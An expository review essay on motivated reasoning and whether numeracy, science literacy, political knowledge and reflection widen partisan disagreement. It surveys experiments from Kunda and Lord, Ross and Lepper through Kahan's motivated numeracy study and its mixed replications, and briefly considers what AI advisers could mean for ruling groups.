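# Motivated reasoning and whether greater cognitive sophistication entrenches ideology

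## What are motivated reasoning and cognitive sophistication?

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence or arguments partly by whether they support a conclusion one wants to reach. For example, a heavy coffee drinker might criticize a study linking caffeine to disease but accept an equally weak study that found caffeine harmless. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, trace the observation back to Francis Bacon in 1620 and list modern studies of it on topics including capital punishment, veganism and video games. Cognitive sophistication is an umbrella term for measured qualities that might be expected to protect people from motivated reasoning: numeracy, science literacy, political knowledge, education and the disposition to reflect.

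Researchers disagree about whether these qualities protect people from motivated reasoning. Some well-known studies report that people who score highest on measures of them interpret political evidence in the most partisan way, so the best reasoners on opposing sides disagree most. If these studies are right, better schooling and information will not settle political conflicts over facts and might intensify them.

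### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The modern account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Since the 1970s, critics had argued that people draw flattering conclusions about themselves because those conclusions seem plausible given their existing beliefs, so motives weren't needed to explain the findings. Kunda replied by explaining how motives could influence reasoning.

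People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate. When they have a directional goal, they want a particular answer and use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. A person can hold both goals strongly at once. For example, a patient reading about a test result may badly want to know the truth and also want the result to be benign.

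Accuracy goals improve reasoning up to a point. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of this before they saw the information. The psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people still judged unwelcome research on the death penalty more harshly when told to be objective, but not when asked what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite.

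The dispute about sophistication depends on a limit to what directional goals can do. Kunda held that people cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Bias enters when they search for support, because they recall convenient memories or pick a convenient statistical rule without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different ones. In one set of experiments, students who came to think introversion desirable recalled introverted memories of themselves more readily. Such students also rated themselves as less extraverted, yet the extraverts among them still rated themselves well above the introverts.

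Kunda's 1987 experiment is a good attempt to separate the effects of motive from those of belief. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Men showed no such pattern, though they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine. The interpretation depends heavily on that assumption, but a difference in prior beliefs alone would not easily produce this result.

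If people can believe only what they can justify, the size of the bias should depend on the beliefs and rules they can use to justify a conclusion. Kunda argued roughly this, and held that motivation causes the bias. Clever people might then be better at talking themselves into things, or they might be harder to fool, even by themselves, because they notice bad justifications.

### What unmotivated updating looks like

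To call someone's reading of the evidence biased, one needs some idea of an unbiased reading. Researchers usually take theirs from Bayes' rule, which in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The prior and posterior odds express how likely a person thinks a claim is before and after seeing new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the weight of that evidence, measured by how many times better it fits the claim than the alternative. A ratio of 3 is modest evidence for the claim, a ratio of 1/3 is modest evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

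In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which Daphne, a Democrat, and Rita, a Republican, read the same study supporting human-caused climate change. Both give the study a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 (33%) that humans are causing climate change and ends at 1.5 to 1 (60%). Rita starts at 0.01 to 1 (1%) and ends at 0.03 to 1 (3%). Rita tripled her odds, as Daphne did, so she did not ignore the evidence, although her low final estimate might make it look that way.

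So a strong prior belief is not in itself a sign of motivated reasoning. Reasoning is motivated when the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on whether they like the conclusion. Suppose Rita had assigned the study a likelihood ratio of 1 because she disliked its result, but would have given full weight to a study with the same methods and the opposite result. Her belief would have stayed at 1% instead of rising to 3%, as it does when she weighs the study honestly. Her mistake would be weighing the two studies differently, but this barely shows in her final belief.

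Researchers therefore try to hold the quality of the evidence fixed and vary only the conclusion it supports. In one experiment, Kahan and two colleagues showed members of the public the credentials of eminent scientists. They told half the participants that a given scientist considered global warming, for example, a high risk, and told the other half that he considered it a low risk. Participants were more likely to call the same scientist an expert when his position matched the prevailing view among people who shared their cultural outlook.

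Even this does not quite settle why they reasoned as they did. Someone already sure that humans are not warming the planet might sincerely infer that a scientist who disagrees cannot know much. That is confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by what they already believe, whether or not they want that belief to be true. Bayes' rule does not forbid this, because it specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, not how to arrive at one. Kahan still counts it as a failure, since a person who reasons this way cannot correct a mistake however good the evidence.

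He argues that the motive is separate from prior belief because researchers can change the motive without changing the belief. His team told people with pro-market views about geoengineering, a technological response to warming that might spare business new limits on emissions. Those people then rated the evidence for warming as much stronger. The evidence was the same, and presumably so were their prior beliefs about the climate, but accepting the evidence now conflicted less with their pro-market views.

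Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that desires and prior beliefs usually both contribute. They also report a dispute over whether it is irrational to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more harshly. Expecting flaws in arguments against a worldview makes sense if someone reached it through sound experience, but compounds the error if they reached it by choosing agreeable sources. Experiments can show how people reason, but not what standard their reasoning should meet.

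### Beliefs as badges

The political research mostly concerns one kind of directional goal, keeping beliefs that mark membership of a valued group. Motivated reasoning with this goal is called identity-protective cognition. Kahan starts from the observation that Americans' views on whether humans are heating the earth and whether concealed-carry laws increase crime go together and split along political lines, even though the two questions share no evidence. He thinks the answers have become signs of which political camp a person belongs to.

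He also argues that holding a belief to show loyalty to a group can be rational. One citizen's view of climate change or guns alters neither the risk nor the policy, so getting the facts wrong does not leave her worse off. But she can lose her friends if she breaks with them over it. The belief is mainly useful to her for showing whose side she is on, so she benefits from reading the evidence in a way that supports it, and she does this without deciding to. The harm comes when millions of people do the same and citizens cannot agree on facts the country needs.

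The argument assumes that the belief has no practical consequences for the person who holds it. Kunda pointed out, however, that people play down the early symptoms of skin cancer, where the mistake may kill them. High personal stakes evidently do not eliminate motivated reasoning, though it can then no longer be excused as harmless to the reasoner. Some psychologists would trace every case of motivated reasoning to the self-concept, so that even a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of who he is. Hutmacher and colleagues regard it as an open question whether identity explains every case.

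### How researchers measure sophistication

One of the most widely used measures of cognitive sophistication is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to test people's tendency to check their first answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent must give the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the correct answer is five cents.

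Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students. 33% got no questions right and 17% got all three right. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% had a perfect score, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo. Respondents who answered ten cents estimated that 92% of people would solve the problem. Those who correctly answered five cents estimated 62%, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too.

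Kahan, Peters and colleagues define numeracy as the ability and disposition to use quantitative information in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). A plain arithmetic problem can test it. Frederick gave one for comparison with the bat-and-ball problem: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The two problems have the same structure, but in this one no wrong answer comes readily to mind, and the respondent has to work out that the bagel costs 12 cents.

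Frederick thought that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem amounted to solving it. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, doubted this and scored the two steps separately. They measured reflection as the share of answers that avoided the tempting error, and calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. By this scoring, someone who answers "twenty cents" instead of the tempting "ten cents" has reflected but miscalculated. Across two studies, numeric ability explained why the test predicted good decisions, and reflection added no predictive power of its own.

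Those decisions involved things like judging risks consistently and managing money, so the result does not directly apply to politics. But it does mean that when high scorers on the reflection test are more partisan, we can't tell from the score alone whether the habit of checking or skill with numbers is responsible. The eight-item numeracy scale that Sinayev and Peters used also contains two items from the reflection test. Political knowledge and education differ even more from what these tests measure. A person can know which conclusion his party favours, and so which one to want, and still be unable to read a simple table of results.

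### Two rival predictions

People use "polarisation" for two different things. A belief gap is the difference between the average beliefs of two opposing groups at one moment. Attitude polarisation occurs when a person who sees evidence or arguments moves further in the direction they already leaned. A gap can grow without attitude polarisation. Daphne and Rita were 32 points apart before reading the study and 57 points apart afterwards, though both had moved towards the same conclusion and neither had polarised.

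Attitudes can polarise when people weigh evidence unequally. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks the odds that it deters crime are 2 to 1, and an opponent puts them at 1 to 2. They read two equally good studies, one for deterrence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one against with a ratio of 1/3. The two ratios cancel, so neither reader should change their mind. But if each gives full weight to the congenial study (the one that supports what they already believe or would like to be true) and none to the other, the supporter's probability that the death penalty deters crime rises from 67% to 86%, and the opponent's falls from 33% to 14%.

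Lord, Ross and Lepper found a similar pattern in a famous 1979 experiment. Participants criticized the methods of whichever study contradicted them, and afterwards said they held their original views more firmly. Kahan admires the design but notes the objection that participants reported this change themselves, soon after the experimenters had asked for their opinions, when they may not have wanted to look easily swayed.

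A single survey can show that highly numerate partisans are further apart in their beliefs than less numerate ones, but it cannot show that any of them changed their beliefs, let alone that numeracy caused the change.

Kahan and colleagues contrasted two theses about reasoning skill. According to the science comprehension thesis, people disagree about risks because many of them know little science and reason poorly, so disagreement should shrink as skill rises. According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, skilled people use their skill selectively to make the data fit their own side's position, so disagreement persists or grows as skill rises. Their experiment with data on gun control favoured the identity-protective thesis, but other researchers have since disputed the result. A third possibility is that skilled people simply start from firmer prior beliefs.

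The answer matters for any ruling group, meaning a small set of people who hold decisive political power and share an ideology. Such a group will be able to consult AI advisers (AI systems that supply facts, arguments or counsel before a person decides), which will give it far more analytic skill than its members have. If analytic skill reduces disagreement, this help should correct what is false in the group's ideology. If skill instead helps people defend what they already believe, the advisers will make the ideology harder to dislodge. Kahan's excuse for ordinary citizens does not cover rulers, because rulers' beliefs do change policy, although other people may bear most of the harm from their errors.

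## Do people who know more and reflect more disagree more along political lines?

Studies have repeatedly found that Americans who know more science and are better with numbers are more politically divided over climate change than other Americans. Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends to other topics and countries, and about whether skill causes it.

### What the death-penalty experiment measured

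Many later studies borrowed the design of the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which made attitude polarisation famous but did not measure sophistication. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one that they do not. For each study, a first card gave only the result, and a second gave the method and critics' objections to it. After each card, the students rated how far their own view had moved, on a scale from -8 to 8.

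Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated the other study 1.8 points better. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

After the first card, which gave only a study's result, both sides reported moving towards that result. They diverged only after the second card, which gave the study's details and criticisms of it. Opponents who read the pro-deterrence study reported a shift of 0.4 points towards the death penalty after the first card, but a shift of 0.9 points against it after the second. This fits Kunda's view that people need materials to build a justification.

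One problem with the finding that mixed evidence polarises people is that it relied on their own reports of how their opinions had changed. Later researchers instead asked for opinions before and after the reading and took the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find it on capital punishment, but in self-reported change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that true polarisation after mixed evidence does happen but is infrequent, and that some apparent polarisation is people with no opinion forming one.

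The second problem is that every student read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online in 2014. These participants rated the two studies much as the students had and reported even larger shifts in their views. But they were part of an experiment with 686 participants, which randomly varied how much evidence on each side a person saw. The published correction, *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, reports that reading two studies that found deterrence, instead of two that found none, raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 points among opponents. The estimates for opponents were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they don't suggest that opponents became more opposed.

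The finding that people rate studies in a biased way holds up well, but the finding that they polarise mostly does not. People can rate a study as poor and still move slightly towards its conclusion.

### Political knowledge as ammunition

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and search harder for ways to refute them. If so, knowing more should make it easier to refute those arguments, as Taber and Lodge (2006) predicted in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*.

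Taber and Lodge studied students in introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in the first study and 136 in the second. They compared the top and bottom thirds of scorers on a 17-question test of general political knowledge (for example, what share of Congress can override a veto). The arguments were about affirmative action and gun control and came from interest groups and party platforms. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which ought to encourage accuracy.

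In one task, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, seeing only the sources before they chose. Knowledgeable students took 70–75% of theirs from groups on their own side. On average, knowledgeable opponents of gun control chose six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Prior attitudes affected the ratings of the most knowledgeable third in both studies and on both issues. They clearly affected the ratings of the least knowledgeable third in only one of the four comparisons, gun control in the first study, where that group was as biased as the most knowledgeable third. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions also spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their views. In the second study, students wrote down their thoughts. Knowledgeable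 students wrote more of them, and most of the extra thoughts attacked arguments they disliked.

Taber and Lodge also measured attitude change rather than asking people to report it. They asked the same six questions before and after each task and calculated how the second score depended on the first. A slope of 1 means that opinions stayed where they were. A slope above 1 means that people on both sides became more extreme, by about 27% if the slope is 1.27.

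| Task and issue | Bottom third in knowledge | Top third in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments, affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Rating arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 |

The top third polarised in all four rows, but I would not put much weight on any single row. Each figure comes from about 40 people, the two gun-control figures for the top third are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and in the first row the bottom third polarised nearly as much.

 

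Inconsistent answers may also explain the low slopes in the bottom third. People who know little about an issue answer questions about it less consistently, and inconsistency on the first questionnaire pulls the slope below 1 whether or not anyone reasons in a biased way. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that they measured knowledge and did not assign it, but they resist the conclusion that ignorant citizens are fairer. The bottom third held views about as extreme as the top third's, and Taber and Lodge think this group showed less bias because it lacked the means and motivation to defend those views.

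### Science literacy, numeracy and reflection

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk that climate change poses to health, safety or prosperity from 0 to 10. They also took a standard quiz on basic science (do antibiotics kill viruses?) and solved fourteen numerical word problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of -0.05 for science literacy and -0.09 for numeracy. It should have risen if people play down climate change because they cannot follow the science.

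The researchers then divided people by cultural outlook. Hierarchical individualists, who accept traditional social rankings and dislike interference with individual choice, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4. Concern rose with the combined science and numeracy score among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (-0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers, as it was for nuclear power.

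These correlations are tiny. Squaring them shows that the scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists and 0.6% among egalitarian communitarians. By contrast, the two groups differ in concern by more than four points out of ten. Popular accounts in which the cleverest citizens are the most partisan greatly exaggerate the effect. The survey does count against the expectation that the gap should shrink as people learn more. Kahan and his co-authors proposed that skilled people are better at fitting evidence to their group's position, but they called this explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

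In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), Kahan had American adults take the Cognitive Reflection Test and then judge whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others that people who reject it score higher. Participants tended to think better of the test when told that their own side scored higher, and Kahan found that the people with the highest scores were the most likely to do this. Liberals and conservatives scored about equally well, and conservatives were not especially prone to the bias.

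This is stronger evidence than a survey, because Kahan changed only the conclusion and kept the test the same. But the test mixes reflection with skill at numbers, and the effect was largest among people who got every question right, who were the smallest group.

### Where the gap does not widen

*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) examined whether climate change was typical. It used the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans, to study beliefs on six topics: stem-cell research, the big bang, human evolution, climate change, genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Education was measured by highest degree, science courses taken at school and college, and a quiz on scientific facts. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Fischhoff worked, people were divided by both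 politics and religion on stem cells, the big bang and evolution, and by politics alone on climate change. On these four topics, better-educated people were further apart than less-educated people.

On genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who knew more science were not more divided along political or religious lines. Many people worry about modified crops, but those worries are not confined to one party or religious group. On all six topics, people who trusted science more were more likely to accept the scientific findings.

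In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022), Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue that researchers have generalized from a few unusual cases, chiefly climate change, evolution and vaccination. They tested a wider range of contentious scientific issues and found surprisingly little partisan disagreement on most of them, and only weak evidence that sophistication makes such disagreement worse. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to hold the scientific view whatever their politics, and basic science knowledge predicted beliefs most consistently.

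The United States may be an unusual case too. *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs in more developed countries* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2021) compared 64 countries. In poorer and middle-income countries, more educated people were more likely to believe in climate change. In richer countries, right-wing views weakened that relationship, but in a typical rich country more educated right-wingers were still a little more likely to believe in climate change than less educated ones. In the 2012 American survey, by contrast, the more science-literate hierarchical individualists were more sceptical.

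People who know more seem to disagree more along political lines only when the topic has become a marker of group membership. Identity-protective cognition predicts this pattern, but so do several other explanations.

### Intelligence, open-mindedness and curiosity

Psychologists who study intelligence have mostly found it unrelated to myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and generate evidence in favour of one's own prior opinions. The concept is close to motivated reasoning but does not specify a motive. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability*, Stanovich and West (2007) had more than 1,400 university students judge disputed factual claims that bore on their own lives. For example, they compared how smokers and non-smokers judged claims about smoking. Students with higher cognitive ability showed about as much bias as the rest. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and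 Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed studies using several such methods and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

If that is right, it is a problem for both theses that Kahan and his colleagues contrasted, since both imply that ability makes a difference. The findings may conflict partly because the groups measured different things. Taber and Lodge tested political knowledge, which helps people know what their side thinks and argue for it. Intelligence tests don't measure that knowledge. University students also vary less in ability than the public does, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

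Actively open-minded thinking looks like a better candidate for protection against polarization. It is the disposition to look for reasons why one might be wrong and to give them weight, and researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements describing it. Kahan and Corbin (2016), in *A note on the perverse effects of actively open-minded thinking on climate-change polarization*, found that the partisan gap over climate change grew with scores on this scale. Stenhouse, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The potential role of actively open-minded thinking in preventing motivated reasoning about controversial science*, found little sign of this, and reported that people who scored higher were more likely to agree with scientists. A weakness of the scale is that it relies on self-description, since someone can sincerely endorse considering contrary evidence and still be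 sure that his opponents are the ones who ignore it.

Research on science curiosity, the wish to seek out scientific information for pleasure, gave a more hopeful result. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (Kahan, Landrum and colleagues, 2017) reports that among both liberals and conservatives, more curious people saw more risk in climate change, and the gap between the two groups did not widen with curiosity. Curious people who were offered a choice of news stories also tended to pick the one with the surprising headline, even if it went against their politics. But choosing to read an article is not the same as changing one's mind, and curious people might differ from others in ways that the survey did not capture.

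### Why the correlation does not identify a cause

At least four things other than biased reasoning could make the belief gap wider among the sophisticated people in these surveys.

One possible explanation, suggested by Drummond and Fischhoff, is that better-educated people are simply more aware of which side their political or religious community has taken. A conservative who has never heard that climate change divides the parties has no partisan reason to doubt it. If he learns the party line, he could adopt it without reasoning about the evidence at all.

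Interest in politics is another possible explanation for a link between knowledge and political disagreement. People who care about politics read more, argue more and score higher on tests of political knowledge, and their interest may also make their opinions firmer. Causation could also run the other way, if people study a subject because they want to win arguments about it.

Careless answers would also make the political gap appear to grow with knowledge, even if nobody reasoned in a biased way. Suppose that, at every level of knowledge, conservatives who answer carefully rate the risk of climate change at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and liberals rate it at 7. If 30% of the least knowledgeable respondents on each side tick a box at random, those random answers will average 5. The least knowledgeable conservatives will then average 3.6 and the least knowledgeable liberals 6.4, a gap of 2.8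 points, while the most knowledgeable, who all answer carefully, will show the full 4-point gap.

Finally, sophisticated people may start with firmer or better-informed beliefs and update them honestly. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that attitudes can polarise even when people evaluate the evidence without bias.

To choose among these explanations, researchers have to observe how people handle evidence. Fischer, Huff and Said (2022) did this with a sample of the American public in *Polarized climate change beliefs*. They first reproduced the familiar correlation, with a wider political gap among the more science-literate. They then looked at how the same people interpreted evidence about the climate and revised their beliefs over repeated rounds of it. If science literacy drives motivated reasoning, the more science-literate should have been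 more biased at these steps, but the researchers found little support for that. This is only one study on one topic, though it is the topic where the correlation is best established.

In two experiments on human-caused climate change, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tried to strengthen people's political motivations. If sophisticated people use their skill to serve those motivations, stronger motivations should have driven them further apart, but this did not happen. This null result is informative only if the manipulation worked, and a few minutes in an experiment may add little to loyalties that people have held for years.

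Researchers can't randomly assign numeracy or reflection, at least not quickly, but they can randomly assign the conclusion that a set of data supports, as Kahan did with the reflection test. They can then see whether skilled people respond to the change more than others do. The best-known experiment of this kind used a table of invented figures on gun control, and most of the case for motivated numeracy depends on it.

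## What did the motivated numeracy experiment find, and has it been replicated?

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked which conclusion the results supported. People misread the table more often when the right answer went against their politics, and this bias was larger among more numerate people. Only the second finding supports motivated numeracy, the claim that numerate people use their skill selectively.

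Kahan and colleagues circulated the experiment as a working paper in 2013 and published it in 2017. Many other researchers have repeated it in some form. Most also found the bias, but most did not find that it grows with numeracy.

### A table designed to mislead

The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally diverse sample in the spring of 2013. The researchers measured numeracy with nine word problems. Eight came from a standard scale that includes all but one of the questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the ninth was the missing question. The average score was 3.7 out of 9.

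Each participant saw one of four versions of the same problem. Two versions described a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and gave the number of patients who had got better or worse after two weeks, with and without the cream. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. One version gave the counts below, without the percentages.

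| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

In this trial, people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. To see this, one has to compare proportions. With the cream, about three people got better for each one who got worse (223 against 75), and without it about five did (107 against 21). Two quicker comparisons wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is that most people who used it got better, but so did most people who didn't, and rashes often clear up by themselves. The other is that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), but more than twice as many people used it (298 against 128).

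Kahan and his co-authors chose the counts so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. The second skin-cream version kept the same numbers but swapped the column headings, so the correct answer was that the cream helped.

The other two versions concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns counted cities where crime had risen or fallen over the next year. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the counts for one version. Crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Judging by the raw counts, the ban seems to increase crime. But crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so cities with a ban did better.

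A liberal who favours gun control will dislike the tempting answer in that version, so she has a reason to recheck the numbers. A conservative will like it and may not recheck them. Swapping the headings reverses these reactions. If numerate people use their skill selectively, they should outperform less numerate people mainly when they dislike the tempting answer.

### Accuracy by numeracy and politics

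Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random. In the skin-cream versions, even people in the top half for numeracy were right only 48% of the time. Accuracy reached 75% only among those who scored seven or more out of nine, roughly the top tenth. In the gun-control versions, 57% of that group answered correctly.

Political outlook made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table. For the gun-control table, the researchers used a statistical model to compare people clearly to the left of the average participant with people clearly to the right. They measured how much more often partisans got the answer right when it suited their side than when it suited the other side. This gap was 25 percentage points for people who scored three on the numeracy test and 45 points for people who scored seven. The 20-point difference between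 these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

The gap grew because numeracy helped people only when the right answer was welcome. When the data showed that crime had risen under the ban, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate conservatives to see it. When the data showed that crime had fallen, highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate liberals to see it. When the right answer was unwelcome, high numeracy improved accuracy by only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. In this experiment, highly numerate people were therefore no worse than others at reading unwelcome data, and perhaps slightly better, but they lost most of the advantage they had when the right answer was welcome.

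Kahan and his co-authors used the same figures to argue that people did not simply give their side's answer without looking at the table. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as highly numerate ones whenever the right answer suited their side.

One reason for caution is that numeracy made little difference until scores were high, and only about 110 participants scored seven or more. Roughly 55 of them would have seen a gun-control table, which leaves about 14 for each combination of political side and correct answer. The model uses data from all the participants, but its estimate for highly numerate partisans depends heavily on these few. The researchers also had not predicted that people would be 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban increasing crime. They suggested that many people on both sides had expected a gun ban not to work.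 If so, both expectations and political loyalties affected people's answers.

### Do people misread unwelcome data?

Researchers have found the bias in several countries, using topics that divide people there. In one experiment, Thérese Lind asked 1,015 Swedes to interpret figures on refugee intake and crime (Linköping University, 2019). Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) report in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that 69.3% of participants in that experiment got the right answer when it fitted their outlook, compared with 50.5% when it did not.

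Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, asked mostly British participants to judge from a table of data whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalisation. Participants with more egalitarian views tended to be more accurate overall, but not when the table showed that stricter rules worked.

The bias does not appear on every topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave Democrats and Republicans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The two groups were about equally accurate on each topic.

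But Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, did find a bias about masks. They compared people by their attitude to mask mandates, not by party, and most of their participants were Republicans. Each participant judged two invented studies of mandates in schools, one showing that they worked and one that they backfired. The more people favoured mandates, the more they tended to read both studies as supporting them. Among the Republicans surveyed during recruitment in February 2021, only about 30% opposed mandates. A comparison between parties would therefore have put many supporters of mandates on the Republican side, which may be why Maguire's team saw no difference.

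The best estimate for the United States comes from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel and found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The effect is clear but much smaller than the gaps in the original experiment, partly because Kahan and colleagues reported theirs for people some way to the left and right of average.

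Part of the bias seems to come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered once, then saw the same table again with some help. One experiment added a text explaining how to do the calculation, and the bias shrank only slightly. Another added the percentages to the table, and the bias shrank substantially. People who refused to accept an unwelcome answer would have rejected the percentages too. Many people seem to fall back on their beliefs when a calculation looks like too much work, even if someone has just told them how to do it.

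### Does the bias grow with numeracy?

The first published challenge came from Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They found that people misread unwelcome data, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the figures before answering, highly numerate people were more likely than less numerate people to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people are biased when they come up with an answer but not when they evaluate the reasons for one.

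In a 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research project, the psychologist Mark Brandt disputed that this was a failed replication. The study had 66 participants, all students, and only 1% were conservative. Having each student solve several problems made it easier to compare the problems, but not to compare students by numeracy or politics. Brandt thought the study provided almost no evidence about motivated numeracy, though he found its work on reducing bias useful. His objection also weakens the hopeful result about competing interpretations, which relies on comparing more and less numerate people in the same small sample.

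Kahan and Peters reported in 2017 that they had replicated their own result with 1,596 people. Connor and colleagues also list three successful replications by other teams. Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians with data on climate change, Washburn and Skitka used several American controversies, including health care and nuclear power, and Khanna and Sood ran three studies on firearms.

Stagnaro and colleagues report a much less favorable count. They list Nurse and Grant as the only independent success, six studies as failures and three as mixed, and their count omits Washburn and Skitka and Khanna and Sood. One reason for such disagreement is that researchers use the term "motivated numeracy effect" in different ways. Connor and colleagues say that they reproduced the effect, but they mean the bias itself. They found no sign that the bias was larger among numerate participants, and Stagnaro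 and colleagues list their study as a failure.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested the claim directly in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They committed publicly to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the result they wanted. They found the bias again but did not reproduce the effect of numeracy, although Stagnaro and colleagues classify the study as mixed.

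In Lind's Swedish experiment, people with higher numerical ability showed less bias. Hutmacher and his co-authors also concluded that numeracy reduces bias, but their evidence is weaker. They calculated how far each person's answers to the two mask studies leaned one way, and found that numerate people leaned less. However, infections had risen in most schools in both studies, with or without a mandate. Someone who looked only at the schools with a mandate would conclude both times that mandates increase infections, and would score as strongly biased against masks whatever their actual views. Numerate people make this mistake less often, so they would score as less biased even if politics affected their answers just as much. The more direct test, whether attitudes affected numerate people's answers less, was not statistically significant.

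Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. Someone who gives a wrong answer may have misread the table, or may have read it correctly and then given the answer their side prefers. Khanna and Sood told people about the payment after they had seen the figures, when it could affect only what they reported. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023) announced the payment before showing partisans a table about mask mandates, so it could also affect how carefully they read. Based on earlier evidence, they expected payment to reduce the bias. Stagnaro and colleagues list this study among those that did not find motivated numeracy.

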